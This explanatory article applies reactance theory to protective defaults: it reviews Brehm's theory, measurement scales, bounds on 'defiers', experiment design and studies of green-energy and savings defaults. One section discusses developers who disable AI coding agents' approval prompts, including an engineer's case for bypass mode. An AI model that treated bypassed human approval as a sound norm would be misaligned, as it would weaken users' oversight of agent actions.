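# Psychological reactance and backfire against protective defaults

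## What reactance is and what a protective default does

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom when something seems to threaten it or take it away. The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the idea in his 1966 book *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*, and researchers have since used it to explain why health warnings, laws and sales pitches sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. A protective default is a setting that is meant to prevent harm and applies unless the user changes it, such as making new accounts private or requiring confirmation before a program deletes anything. Because users can change these settings, reactance could lead them to turn off the protection, though researchers disagree about how often this happens.

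A recent example involves a coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before they act. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer recalls a busy production release during which Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked for the fourteenth time whether it could run a command that reads server logs. The developer had already approved that command several times in the same session. The developer spent a week listing permitted commands by category, more than eighty patterns in all, but the questions continued. They stopped when the developer allowed every shell command except three that wipe whole directories, though some returned two weeks later.

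This may have been reactance, but annoyance, tiredness and plain preference also fit the story. Someone who feels treated as a beginner might write that the default that protected new users was "punishing experienced ones". But the same passage also describes how, at each prompt, the developer had to read the command, judge it, approve it and then find their place in the release again. The developer also still wanted to decide separately about production deployments and messages sent to other people, which looks more like a preference about when to be asked than resistance to being asked at all.

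Another engineer, Fisher, argues for a more radical setting for reasons that don't depend on feeling restricted. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, he observes that after a handful of harmless requests, he approves new ones without really reading them. He would rather limit what the agent's credentials can reach and then let it run without asking for approval.

### Brehm's theory

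*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the research since Brehm, explains that in reactance theory a person has a freedom only if they know that a behaviour is open to them and feel able to do it. Freedoms can involve beliefs and feelings as well as actions. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) therefore concludes in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that losing a freedom cannot arouse reactance if nobody perceived it.

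The next step is a threat, which is anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise, from an attempt at persuasion to a rule. An outright ban eliminates the freedom. Even a favour can threaten a freedom if the person feels pressed to return it.

The threat arouses reactance, and reactance drives the person to get the freedom back. The direct way is to do the forbidden thing or refuse the recommended one, which researchers call a boomerang effect. As an example Rosenberg and colleagues cite a report that underage American students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. (A change in the law is no controlled experiment, and other things may have affected student drinking in the same years.)

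People who cannot or will not defy a limit directly may come to value the forbidden option more, or attack whoever imposed the limit. They may also exercise a related freedom. Reynolds-Tylus gives the example of someone who responds to a warning against binge drinking by turning to cigarettes or marijuana. Similarly, the developer might come to like unattended agents more, write a blog post calling the vendor patronising, or disable an unrelated safeguard. Counting how many people switch a default off would miss all of these responses.

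In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) draw on research on goals to propose why forbidding an option can make it more appealing. People judge an action partly by how well it seems to serve a goal, and an action that visibly harms one goal can look especially effective for another. For example, the worse ice cream seems for a diet, the more enjoyable people expect it to be. Schumpe and Leander offer this as an explanation for existing findings on reactance, and they say that theorising about the motivational process remains incomplete.

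### What makes reactance stronger

Brehm expected reactance to grow with the importance of the freedom, and to be stronger when nothing else meets the same need. Taking a food away, for example, matters more to a hungry person who has no other. Rosenberg and colleagues also point to experiments in which more severe threats produced more reactance. The person's state of mind may matter as well. In a 2021 study by Rosenberg and Siegel, a controlling message aroused the most reactance in participants who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among those who felt uncertain, it made no difference whether the message was controlling or supportive.

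Reactance also depends on how many freedoms are at stake, and an early experiment on this bears closely on defaults. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, asked women studying psychology at Duke University for their opinions on fifteen issues, each on a 31-point scale. Every student then learned that she would write short essays on five of the issues and that a partner in another room would choose the side. She then received a note, supposedly from the partner but written by the experimenter, assigning the side she already favoured. In the control group, the note politely stated a preference, "if it's all right with you". In the other two groups, it announced a decision: "I've decided we will both agree with this" (or disagree).

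The students rated the first issue again before writing anything. Those who got the polite note had moved 1.37 points further towards their own side. Those who got the order and expected no more orders had moved 0.27 points away from their own side, but their difference from the control group could easily be chance. Those who expected orders on all five essays had moved 4.17 points away, significantly more than either other group. Dislike of the partner does not seem to explain this, since all three groups rated her about equally likeable.

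So people who already held a position drifted from it because someone told them to hold it. The worry is that protective defaults will similarly produce *defiers*, people who would choose protection if left alone but reject it when it is the default. The experiment is weak support for this, though. It had about thirty students per group and measured opinions about church schools, and responses in the last group varied widely. An earlier study by the same two researchers had found no effect of expecting further messages. Rosenberg and colleagues describe later research on the point as sparse, and one of the few studies failed to support it.

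### Condescension

Pressure is enough to cause reactance if the person notices it, even if they lose no options. Researchers therefore ask people how much a message threatened their freedom, often with the questionnaire item "The message tried to make a decision for me". Wording alone can change people's answers, and reactance experiments typically compare words such as "must" and "should" with "perhaps" and "maybe".

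Condescension adds to the pressure of a message. If a freedom depends on feeling able to use it, a message that treats readers as unfit to judge threatens that freedom, even when every option remains available. Rosenberg and colleagues report a comparison in which adolescents who saw anti-drug advertisements with lines such as "It's your health, your body, your brain" reported lower intentions to use cannabis than those who saw lines such as "Only complete idiots would do drugs". However, the lines differ in both rudeness and control, so the comparison cannot establish which caused the difference in intentions. Messages can also annoy people for reasons unrelated to freedom, and Reynolds-Tylus mentions grammatical errors and poor fonts.

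### State and trait reactance

State reactance is the response to a single perceived threat to freedom. Brehm thought nobody could measure it directly, but since 2005 researchers have mostly treated it as a blend of anger and negative thoughts. Trait reactance is a person's general readiness to respond this way. The best-known questionnaire for it, the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, has fourteen items, including "I find contradicting others stimulating".

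Trait and state reactance can interact. In a 2024 study of messages about COVID-19 vaccination, calling the vaccine mandatory instead of voluntary raised state reactance only among people who already scored high on the trait. Knowing users' trait reactance would therefore help predict whether a default will provoke them, but the trait scales are a questionable measure. Some researchers suspect that they capture little more than mood, and Brehm himself, writing with Anca Miron in 2006, preferred to treat reactance as a temporary motivational state.

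### Why defaults usually hold

Most people leave most defaults alone, often without having an opinion of them. To change a setting, a user has to notice it, find it and decide what to do, which takes effort. People can also take a default as a recommendation, because someone who presumably knows the product chose it. The default is also the reference point against which people judge the alternatives. A user who starts with protection sees switching it off as a loss, while a user who starts without it sees the same protection as an extra with drawbacks, and losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size.

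A protective default can backfire because it implies a recommendation. Users who trust the source take that recommendation as advice, but those who don't may see it as an attempt to steer them.

A default with an easy exit should threaten freedom less than a mandate does. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that because defaults preserve autonomy, reactance to them should be rare. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* (2018) gives the standard reply that perceived autonomy is what counts, and that people who sense an attempt to influence them may resist whether or not an exit exists. Both points can be true. An exit that users can reach in a moment should lower the perceived threat, but it can hardly do so if they never discover it.

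In a later version of the theory, motivation depends on how hard the goal is to reach. Reactance should then be weakest when restoring the freedom is very easy or plainly impossible, as Schumpe and Leander explain, and stronger in between. This would account for the finding that people react more just before a restriction takes effect than after it. For defaults, it suggests that a visible off switch provokes little reactance and a buried one provokes more. But when leaving takes a single click, a little irritation is enough to make someone leave. The theory therefore predicts that an easy exit reduces anger, but not necessarily the number of opt-outs (*opt-out* here means leaving a default for any reason).

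A default backfires only if fewer people end up protected than would have been without it, so opt-outs alone don't mean it has failed. If a third of users switch a safeguard off, but only a tenth would have switched it on themselves, the default protects two-thirds of users instead of a tenth.

### Approval prompts and the freedom they might threaten

An approval prompt is an AI agent's request for permission before it takes an action, such as running a script or deleting a file. The agent stops and shows the command, and the user approves it, rejects it, or in many cases tells the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation for Claude Code, describes several settings that differ mainly in who makes the decision.

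| Setting | Who decides about an action that would call for approval | Name in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | The user, each time | Manual |
| Pre-approved actions only | Rules written in advance; the program refuses everything else | dontAsk |
| Automatic review | A second model | auto |
| Bypass mode | Nobody, apart from a few exceptions | bypassPermissions |

The developer with the fourteen prompts used the second setting, with rules so broad that they covered nearly all commands. Fisher defends bypass mode. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has counterparts to the last two rows, called Auto-review and Full Access.

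Some ways of leaving a protective default are easier than others. In Claude Code, a few presses of a keyboard shortcut switch a session from asking first to automatic review, where that is available. Bypass mode needs a special option at launch, and the first interactive session shows a warning in which the user accepts responsibility. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access.

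Claude Code originally started everyone in ask-first mode. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing that default with automatic review, and current versions start interactive terminal sessions in that mode on every plan. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), was that users were approving 97% of the prompts, many of them probably by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

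Approval prompts fit Brehm's theory awkwardly. The theory treats reactance as a response to lost freedom, but a prompt lets the user accept or reject each command. This gives the user more control than automatic review does, and far more than bypass mode, so it is unclear why a prompt would provoke reactance.

The threatened freedom would instead have to be the freedom to delegate or to work without interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the old default safe but acknowledges that a user could not start a large task and walk away. A prompt lets the user decide about the next command but doesn't let them choose not to be asked. On this reading, the complaint in *Stop asking me* is that the developer had already chosen to delegate and the program kept reopening that choice.

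This reading has testable consequences. People have the freedom to delegate only if they know that an agent can run unattended and feel able to let it. A newcomer who has never seen that may find the prompts tedious or reassuring but, on Brehm's account, should not feel deprived of a freedom. A user accustomed to automatic review already has that freedom, and an employer who moved that user back to ask-first would be taking it away. Task length should also matter, because being able to walk away is worth more during a three-hour task than a three-minute one.

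Repeated prompts could increase or reduce reactance. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that a threat which has already aroused reactance makes people more sensitive to the next one, if it comes before they have calmed down. On that view, the fourteenth prompt would irritate people more than the first. But people also habituate to repeated prompts, and someone who has stopped reading them is unlikely to feel controlled by them. Every prompt also takes time, even if the user doesn't feel restricted. The settings file doesn't show whether a developer turned the prompts off to save that time or because they disliked being supervised.

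## How to tell reactance from other reasons for switching a default off

For decades, when a message failed or its audience did the opposite of what it urged, researchers often blamed reactance without checking whether anyone had felt a threat to their freedom. Reynolds-Tylus links this habit to the old belief that reactance couldn't be measured directly. Software companies are also tempted to assume reactance when users switch a safeguard off.

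At least five explanations other than reactance would leave the same opt-out entry in a company's logs. To tell them apart, the company has to change one thing at a time, such as the wording of a prompt or how often it appears, and see whether the opt-out rate changes.

### Five rival explanations

Friction is the time, clicks and interruption that a setting imposes on its user. It accumulates, so someone who tolerates the first prompt may switch the protection off after the thirtieth while still thinking it sensible. If friction is the reason, fewer prompts should mean fewer opt-outs, and a politer prompt that takes just as long to read should make no difference. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) describes users as having a limited amount of effort to give to security. Once they reach that limit, they can follow new advice only by dropping some of the old. A user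 might therefore switch off one program's safeguard because another program has started to require more effort.

Habituation is the loss of attention to a prompt that comes with repetition. On its own it gives people little reason to switch the default off, since dismissing a prompt by reflex takes less effort than reading it. The default is more likely to stay on and protect nobody. Habituation can still lead to opt-outs indirectly, if users notice that they no longer read the prompts and conclude that the prompts are useless, as Fisher did. A high approval rate is weak evidence of habituation, because a careful reader who sees only harmless requests will also approve nearly all of them. Better evidence would be approvals that get faster with repetition, or users who approve a planted harmful request as readily as a harmless one.

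The default may also be far from what the user wants. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) describes a simple model in which passive people consider only the default, while active people consider every option and take the one they prefer. In this model, people who opt out are just active people who prefer another option. They should opt out early, during setup or when they first find the setting, and more of them should keep a default that is closer to their preference. The developer with the fourteen prompts, who still wanted to approve production deployments, might have kept a default that required approval only for those.

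Suspicion of the setter's motives works differently, because it changes what the user infers from the default. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy about common marketing tactics together with their assumptions about marketers' goals. People use it alongside what they know about the topic and the persuader. Someone who knows that shops tend to preselect the expensive option will take preselection as a sign that an option is expensive.

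Brown and Krishna (2004) argued in *The Skeptical Shopper* that a default can backfire when shoppers ask why the seller chose it. They pointed out that if defaults worked only through mental limits or attachment to what one already has, people would have no reason to move away from them. In their two experiments, both the size and the direction of the default effect depended on whether shoppers were thinking about the seller's reasons.

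A user can switch a default off out of suspicion without feeling any loss of freedom. For instance, a developer might think that a vendor asks for approval mainly so that it can blame the user for accidents, and switch the prompts off as worthless. Researchers can test for suspicion by keeping the setting and its wording the same and changing who appears to have chosen it. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* mentions experiments by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which naming the policymaker behind a nudge strongly affected whether people accepted it.

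The last alternative explanation is rational neglect. Herley argued that users who ignore security advice are often right to do so, because following it takes more effort than it saves. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Any precaution that takes more than 0.98 seconds a day therefore wastes more time than the attack does. Similarly, twenty ten-second prompts a day would take a developer about fourteen hours over 250 working days, so they would have to prevent at least that much damage to be worthwhile.

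The calculation also depends on who suffers the harm. Herley notes that American banks usually reimburse customers for fraud, which makes precautions worth even less to the customers. A user could likewise have good reason to turn off a safeguard that mostly protects other people, even though the company would have equally good reason to want it left on.

In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested this kind of reasoning with real money. They recruited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5. A script randomly "hacked" and emptied some accounts, and the researchers told each participant whether the risk was 1%, 20% or 50%. Participants could lower the risk with two-factor authentication, but they then had to enter a code from a text message at every login.

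Slightly more than half of the participants made the choice that was best for them once the researchers put a monetary value on their time. More people turned the protection on when the risk was higher, and those who knew how long the protection would take chose differently from those who didn't. This supports a weaker version of Herley's theory, in which people weigh costs against risks but often get the answer wrong. Real users have a harder task because nobody tells them the exact probability of an attack.

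Users who switch a default off because of friction are reacting to the effort it takes, while users showing rational neglect also weigh that effort against the benefit. If opt-outs fall after a company explains that a mistake would be expensive, even though the prompts take just as long, users were probably weighing effort against benefit.

| Explanation | When users leave | Controlling wording | More prompts | Anger | Link with trait reactance |
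|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Soon after noticing the restriction | More opt-outs | Unclear: repetition may renew the threat or dull it | Yes, with a sense of lost freedom | Positive |
| Friction | After the costs have built up | Little effect | More opt-outs | Irritation at the interruption | Weak or none |
| Habituation | Late, if at all | No effect once users stop reading | Less reading, few direct opt-outs | Little | None |
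| Default far from preference | During setup, or on finding the setting | Little effect | Little effect | Little | Weak or none |
| Suspicion of the setter | On learning who chose the default, or why | More opt-outs if it looks like a tactic | Little effect | Possible, aimed at the setter | Possible |
| Rational neglect | When the cost seems to exceed the benefit | Little effect, unless it changes the perceived risk | More opt-outs, especially at low stakes | Little | None |

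These predictions come from reasoning about the mechanisms, and real users may have several reasons for switching a default off. Anger is weak evidence of reactance, because friction and suspicion can cause it too. A company can better distinguish reactance from friction by varying the wording and the number of prompts.

### What the questionnaires measure

To find out whether people feel a threat to their freedom, researchers mostly use four statements that James Dillard and Lijiang Shen published in 2005. Participants rate how much they agree that a message "threatened my freedom to choose", and that it tried to decide for them, manipulate them or pressure them. To study a default, the researcher has to replace "message" with "setting" or "prompt".

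Dillard and Shen measured reactance itself in two parts, anger and negative thoughts. People rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and wrote down whatever had gone through their minds. Coders divided the written answers into single thoughts, removed feelings and irrelevant remarks, and counted the negative ones. This coding takes a lot of work, and some thoughts are ambiguous. "Is this claim true?" could be hostile or curious, so some later researchers have asked participants to classify their own thoughts.

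The view that reactance combines anger and counterarguments comes from a comparison of four definitions. Reactance might consist of counterarguments alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, or both so intertwined that their effects cannot be separated. In experiments on flossing and student drinking, the intertwined version fitted the data best. Stephen Rains reached the same conclusion in a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people. A newer model from researchers at LMU Munich separates the emotional and cognitive processes again, because the older model left the relation between them unclear.

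A good fit shows that anger and negative thoughts go together, but not that a threat to freedom caused them. Kim, Levine and Allen found the same intertwined pattern when a message insulted its readers or argued badly, and *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* reports a replication on a topic where messages could push people the opposite way. So a user who scores high on anger and negative thoughts clearly dislikes the prompt, but may just think it's stupid.

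For this reason, researchers now treat perceived threat as a separate step that must come before anger. In a web experiment with 955 people, *Pushing Reactance Theory* (2024) found strong support for its proposed reactance process over theoretical alternatives. If this process applies to defaults, controlling wording should raise perceived threat, and people who feel more threatened should be angrier and more likely to opt out. Even in a randomised experiment, the link between anger and opting out is only a correlation, because the experimenter assigns the wording, not the anger.

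The threat items also overlap with suspicion. Someone who believes a vendor chose a default for its own profit will probably agree that the setting tried to manipulate them, whether or not they feel less free. It would help to report the manipulation item separately from the one about freedom to choose, and to ask users directly what they think the vendor gains.

A high reactance score does not always mean that people reject the message. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021) showed 4,013 people in Britain one of five animated videos. Three advised eating less sugar, one gave advice about sunscreen and one explained earthquakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, perceived threat averaged 1.46 for the earthquake video, 1.83 for the sunscreen video and between 2.20 and 2.34 for the sugar videos. Viewers of the sugar videos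 still largely agreed with the advice, with averages above 4. Even the earthquake video, which gave no advice, scored 1.56 for anger and negative thoughts combined, so a raw score means little without a comparison group.

Wording can change the scores considerably. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as ordering fast food against medical advice, and to tell a chatbot about it. A direct chatbot replied with "you should not" and an instruction. A polite one suggested an alternative, sometimes after saying that it respected the user's choice. Perceived threat averaged 2.75 out of 7 with the direct chatbot and 2.00 with the polite one, and anger averaged 2.45 and 1.73. Both differences are fairly large for psychology (about 0.75 and 0.7 standard deviations). Even with the direct chatbot, most people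 scored well below the middle of the scale, and nobody had a real setting to switch off.

Measuring trait reactance requires a different questionnaire. Hachaturyan and colleagues used an eleven-item version of the Hong scale, which covers emotional responses to restricted choice, resistance to complying, resistance to influence and dislike of advice. One item reads "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". Average trait scores ranged only from 2.97 to 2.99 across the five groups, while state reactance differed. This would be expected if the scale measures a stable disposition and participants were randomly assigned to the videos.

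The full scale is fairly reliable, unlike its four parts. *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation*, a study of clutter in people's homes, reports reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.80 for the whole scale in two Australian samples. (Reliability measures how closely answers to different items agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.) In an American sample, the parts had reliabilities between 0.48 and 0.63. The lowest was for dislike of advice and recommendations, perhaps the most relevant part for a default that people take as a recommendation. That part has only two items, and short scales tend to have low reliability.

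A trait score can show whether people who generally resist pressure opt out more often than others, but not why a particular person opted out, because someone with a high score can also be busy or want a different setting. It is more informative to test whether the score predicts opt-outs better when the wording is controlling than when it is neutral. If it predicts them equally well in both cases, people with high scores may be opting out because they have different preferences.

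A company should ask trait questions well before users see the default, since an irritating prompt might affect the answers. It should ask about perceived threat only after users have had time to decide, because the question itself can suggest that their freedom is threatened. It should also survey both people who kept the default and people who switched it off. If both groups feel equally threatened, the threat doesn't explain why some opted out.

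### How many defiers can an opt-out rate hide?

Even a perfect record of who opted out leaves a basic uncertainty. In an invented example, a company randomly divides its users into two groups. One group starts with protection on, and 60% keep it. The other starts with protection off, and 30% turn it on.

The default raised protection by 30 percentage points, so it didn't backfire overall. But some of the 40% who opted out may be defiers, who would have chosen protection if it hadn't been the default.

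Everyone belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would do under each default. Let *a* be the share who are always protected, *f* the share who follow the default, *d* the share of defiers and *n* the share who are never protected. With protection on by default, the protected users are the always-protected and the followers. With protection off, they are the always-protected and the defiers. So:

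- *a* + *f* = 0.60
- *a* + *d* = 0.30
- *a* + *f* + *d* + *n* = 1

There are four unknowns and only three equations. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *f* − *d* = 0.30, so the share of followers exceeds the share of defiers by 30 percentage points, whatever the other shares are. The second equation also gives *d* = 0.30 − *a*. Since neither *a* nor *d* can be negative, *d* must lie between 0 and 0.30, and every value in that range fits the data equally well.

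| Defiers | Always protected | Followers | Never protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 15% | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| 30% | 0% | 60% | 10% |

In the top row, none of the users who opted out would have chosen protection without the default, while in the bottom row three-quarters of them would have. The company would see the same percentages in both cases, but in the second, 30% of all users are unprotected because of the default.

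If *p* is the share protected with the default and *q* the share protected without it, the number of defiers lies between these limits:

max(0, *q* − *p*) ≤ *d* ≤ min(*q*, 1 − *p*)

Statisticians call these Fréchet bounds. The lower limit is above zero only when *q* is larger than *p*, meaning the default has backfired. A backfire therefore proves that there are defiers, but there may be defiers even without one. Studying more users would make the two percentages more precise but wouldn't narrow the range between the limits.

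Many economists avoid the problem by assuming that defiers don't exist. Goldin and Reck call this assumption frame monotonicity, meaning that a default moves everyone it affects in the same direction. In the invented example, it would put the company in the top row. The 30% who are always protected and the 40% who never are would then reveal their true preferences, and 43% of these two groups combined would favour protection. Goldin and Reck's model of active and passive people satisfies the assumption, because nobody in it leaves a default out of resentment. But reactance and suspicion would violate it, so an analyst who assumes it cannot use the result to rule them out. Goldin and Reck also show that without the assumption, most people may prefer one option even though a majority picks the other under every observed default.

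Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, learn a little more from the same kind of data. In their illustration, a doctor has six patients who smoke and offers money to quit to three of them, chosen at random. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the other three. The bounds allow zero, one or two defiers, who in this case are patients who would quit without the offer but not with it. There are 20 ways to choose three patients out of six. The observed result would have come from 8 of those 20 choices if there were no defiers, 6 if there were one, and 12 if there were two.

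Two defiers is therefore the best guess, but the result is only one and a half times as likely with two defiers as with none. If the payment had affected nobody, the result would still have had a 9 in 20 chance of occurring. Christy and Kowalski describe such evidence as weak.

To count defiers properly, a company needs to observe the same people under both defaults. It could turn protection on by default for half its users and off for the other half, then swap the defaults when they start a new project or set up a new computer. Someone who rejected protection when it was on by default and chose it when it was off would look like a defier.

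People tend to repeat their earlier choices, which would hide some defiers. In the bank experiment by Redmiles and colleagues, earlier behaviour explained about 35% of the variation in decisions. People also change their minds for unrelated reasons, which would make some of them look like defiers. The company could measure how often this happens by showing a third group the same default both times, then subtract that rate. Asking users in advance what they would choose, with no option preselected, is cheaper, but stating a preference may make them stick to it.

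The number of defiers is also not a direct measure of how many people feel reactance. Some defiers will have acted out of suspicion. Some people who feel reactance will keep the default because switching it off is too much trouble, and others would have gone without protection whatever the default.

### An experiment with four groups

To separate reactance from friction, a company can vary the wording and the number of prompts independently. Suppose a program asks users to review its changes to their files. Half the users see a neutral request, "Review this change before it runs", and half see a controlling one, "You must review this change before it runs". Within each half, some users get a prompt for every change, and others get one prompt per batch. The program should show everyone the same changes, so that only the interruptions differ. The off switch should also be equally easy to find,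 because the effect of a more visible switch in one group could be mistaken for an effect of wording. In an experiment with 814 people, *Antecedents to psychological reactance* found that offering a choice reduced reactance, most clearly when the message was threatening.

If friction is at work, frequent prompts should increase opt-outs under both wordings. If reactance is, the controlling wording should increase them. Habituation would make the difference between the wordings shrink when prompts are frequent, because users stop reading. If each controlling prompt makes people more sensitive to the next, as Siegel and Rosenberg have proposed, the difference should grow. Here is an invented result in which controlling wording matters only when it is frequent:

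| Opt-outs | Few prompts | Many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 13% | 13% |
| Controlling wording | 13% | 15% |

An effect of two percentage points may sound small, but among a million users it is 20,000 people. Detecting it takes a large experiment. For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation for the number of users in each is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

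Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected opt-out rates. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With opt-out rates of 15% and 13%, the formula gives:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1131) / 0.02² ≈ 4,700

So a simple comparison of the two wordings needs about 4,700 users per group. If wording had the same effect whatever the number of prompts, the company could combine the columns of the table and would need only about 2,400 users in each of the four cells.

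An effect confined to one cell is harder to detect. The company has to compare two differences: the gap between the wordings when prompts are frequent, and the same gap when they are rare. All four cells contribute random error to that comparison, so the formula has to include all four:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 3 × 0.1131) / 0.02² ≈ 9,200

That is 9,200 users in each cell, or nearly 37,000 in total. If friction also raised opt-outs to 20% and 22% in the two cells with many prompts, each cell would need about 10,900 users. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect to one point would roughly quadruple the sample.

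Few psychology experiments have nearly this many participants. The experiment on choice had about fifty people in each of its sixteen conditions, enough to detect a fairly large difference in questionnaire scores but not a two-point difference in behaviour. A company that cannot recruit tens of thousands of users could measure perceived threat instead. If controlling wording doesn't raise perceived threat, it is unlikely to cause many opt-outs through reactance.

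### How the experiment could mislead

A common mistake is to count sessions as if they were users. Someone who switches a safeguard off will usually have it off the next day too, so ten sessions from one person contain much less information than one session from each of ten people. With *m* sessions per user and a correlation of *r* between them, the effective sample size is the number of sessions divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If 470 users have ten sessions each and the correlation is 0.5, the 4,700 sessions are equivalent to only about 850 independent observations, far short of the roughly 4,700 needed for one group.

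Cox and colleagues seem to have made a version of this mistake. Each of their 158 participants rated two conversations, but the reported standard errors match those expected from 316 separate people. Their main differences are large enough to survive a correction, but an effect of two percentage points might not be. The company should randomly assign users rather than sessions, and record one outcome for each person.

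People who quit early can also distort the result, since the angriest users may uninstall the program instead of looking for the setting. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 users in each of two groups, 130 opt out under neutral wording and nobody quits. Under controlling wording, 40 quit in the first week and 120 of the remaining 960 opt out. If the company analyses only the people still active at the end of the month, the opt-out rates are 13% and 12.5%, and controlling wording looks slightly better. If it counts everyone assigned to each group, 13% of the first group and 16% of the second either switched protection off or quit. The company should report opting out and quitting separately for everyone assigned, because quitting may have other causes and an uninstalled program does no harm.

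A new prompt attracts attention, so resentment may peak in the first few days and then fade, while friction and habituation take longer to develop. A one-week test could therefore overestimate reactance and miss the users who would have left in the second month. The company should follow users until opt-outs level off, and count time from each user's first prompt, not from the launch date.

A test for reactance should also analyse new and existing users separately. Under Brehm's theory, only people used to working without prompts should show much reactance, so a test run mostly on existing users would overstate how strongly newcomers will react to the same default.

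## What controlled experiments on defaults have found

Researchers who warn that defaults can backfire often cite two experiments, one on green electricity and one on workplace saving. In both, people were less willing to accept an option as a default than to choose it for themselves. However, both used hypothetical choices, and neither measured reactance. Experiments that did measure it, some with real money, have mostly found little.

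### Green electricity

Automatic enrolment can make people feel guilty about leaving. In an earlier experiment by Theotokis and Manganari, people enrolled by default in an imaginary hotel scheme for reusing towels felt guiltier about asking for fresh ones than people who could choose to join. Hedlin and Sunstein (2016), in *Does Active Choosing Promote Green Energy Use*, suspected that this guilt would weaken if the default cost people money, and that resentment might replace it. (This is the same Sunstein who argued a year later that reactance to defaults should be rare.)

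In one experiment, 1,245 Americans imagined an offer of green electricity. One group read that the new programme would enrol them unless they opted out. Another read that they would keep their current provider unless they signed up. A third group read that the government had cancelled their energy plan and that they had to make an active choice between the green provider and the standard one, with neither preselected. Within each group, some people read that green energy cost the same as their current plan, and others that it cost $25 a month more.

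When green and standard energy cost the same, as many people chose green energy under a green default as under active choice. When green energy cost $25 more, 56% chose it under active choice, 39% kept it when it was the default and 26% signed up for it when standard energy was the default, according to Hedlin's account in Angle's *Is guilt a good motivator for pro-social behaviour* (2015).

Whether the green default backfired depends on what it is compared with, because it did 13 percentage points better than the standard default but 17 points worse than active choice. By the Fréchet bounds, at least 17% of people were defiers in the comparison with active choice. With about 200 people in each of the six groups, the true gap in that comparison could plausibly be between 8 and 26 points.

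Hedlin and Sunstein inferred reactance from two other questions. Participants rated how guilty they would feel about not choosing green energy and how much they approved of the way it was offered to them. When green energy cost more, people with the green default expected to feel less guilty about declining it than people with an active choice did. They also gave the green default lower approval ratings than people with the standard default gave theirs, even though the green default enrolled more people. Hedlin attributes the lower ratings to a small minority who opted out and gave the lowest possible rating because automatic enrolment in a more expensive plan upset them.

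This may be right, but people can object to an extra $25 a month without feeling that anyone has threatened their freedom. Another difference between the scenarios could also explain part of the gap. People who opted out of the green default could go back to a cheaper plan they already had. In the active choice group, the government had just cancelled that plan, so nobody could keep it.

Real households have accepted a similar default much more readily. In Scientific American's *The Power of the Nudge to Change Our Energy Future*, a researcher describes a randomised trial he ran with Felix Ebeling of the University of Cologne. The green contract cost slightly more than the conventional one. When households had to opt in, 7.2% chose it, but 69.1% kept it when it was the default, according to The Regulatory Review's *Combatting Climate Change with Human Behavior* (2019).

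Given these figures, defiers can have made up at most 7.2% of households. At least three-quarters of those who left the green default would therefore not have signed up if they had needed to opt in. Many who stayed may simply have done nothing. Households that opted in tended to support an environmentally minded party, while those that kept the default showed no significant tendency to do so. The trial had no active choice group, so it doesn't test the comparison in which Hedlin and Sunstein found a backfire.

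### A savings plan imposed by the government

In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) asked 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine working for a firm that offered a savings account. Employees could deposit up to 8% of their salary each month at an attractive interest rate but couldn't withdraw the money for ten years. A new arrangement would deposit the full 8% automatically until the employee cancelled it.

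One group of students could choose to join this arrangement, with no government involvement. The other two groups read that the government required employers to enrol everyone, and said whether they would opt out. One of these two groups had to say how they felt about the policy before choosing.

| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join, no government involved | 74% | 79% | 78% |
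| Would stay in the government's default, choice asked first | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| Would stay in the government's default, attitude asked first | 42% | 70% | 60% |

In all three countries, fewer students predicted they would stay in the arrangement than predicted they would join it on their own. The gap ranged from 9 points in Israel to 32 in Germany, so by these predictions the default would have backfired. Asking about attitudes first seems to have made German students more likely to leave, but the other two countries showed no clear pattern.

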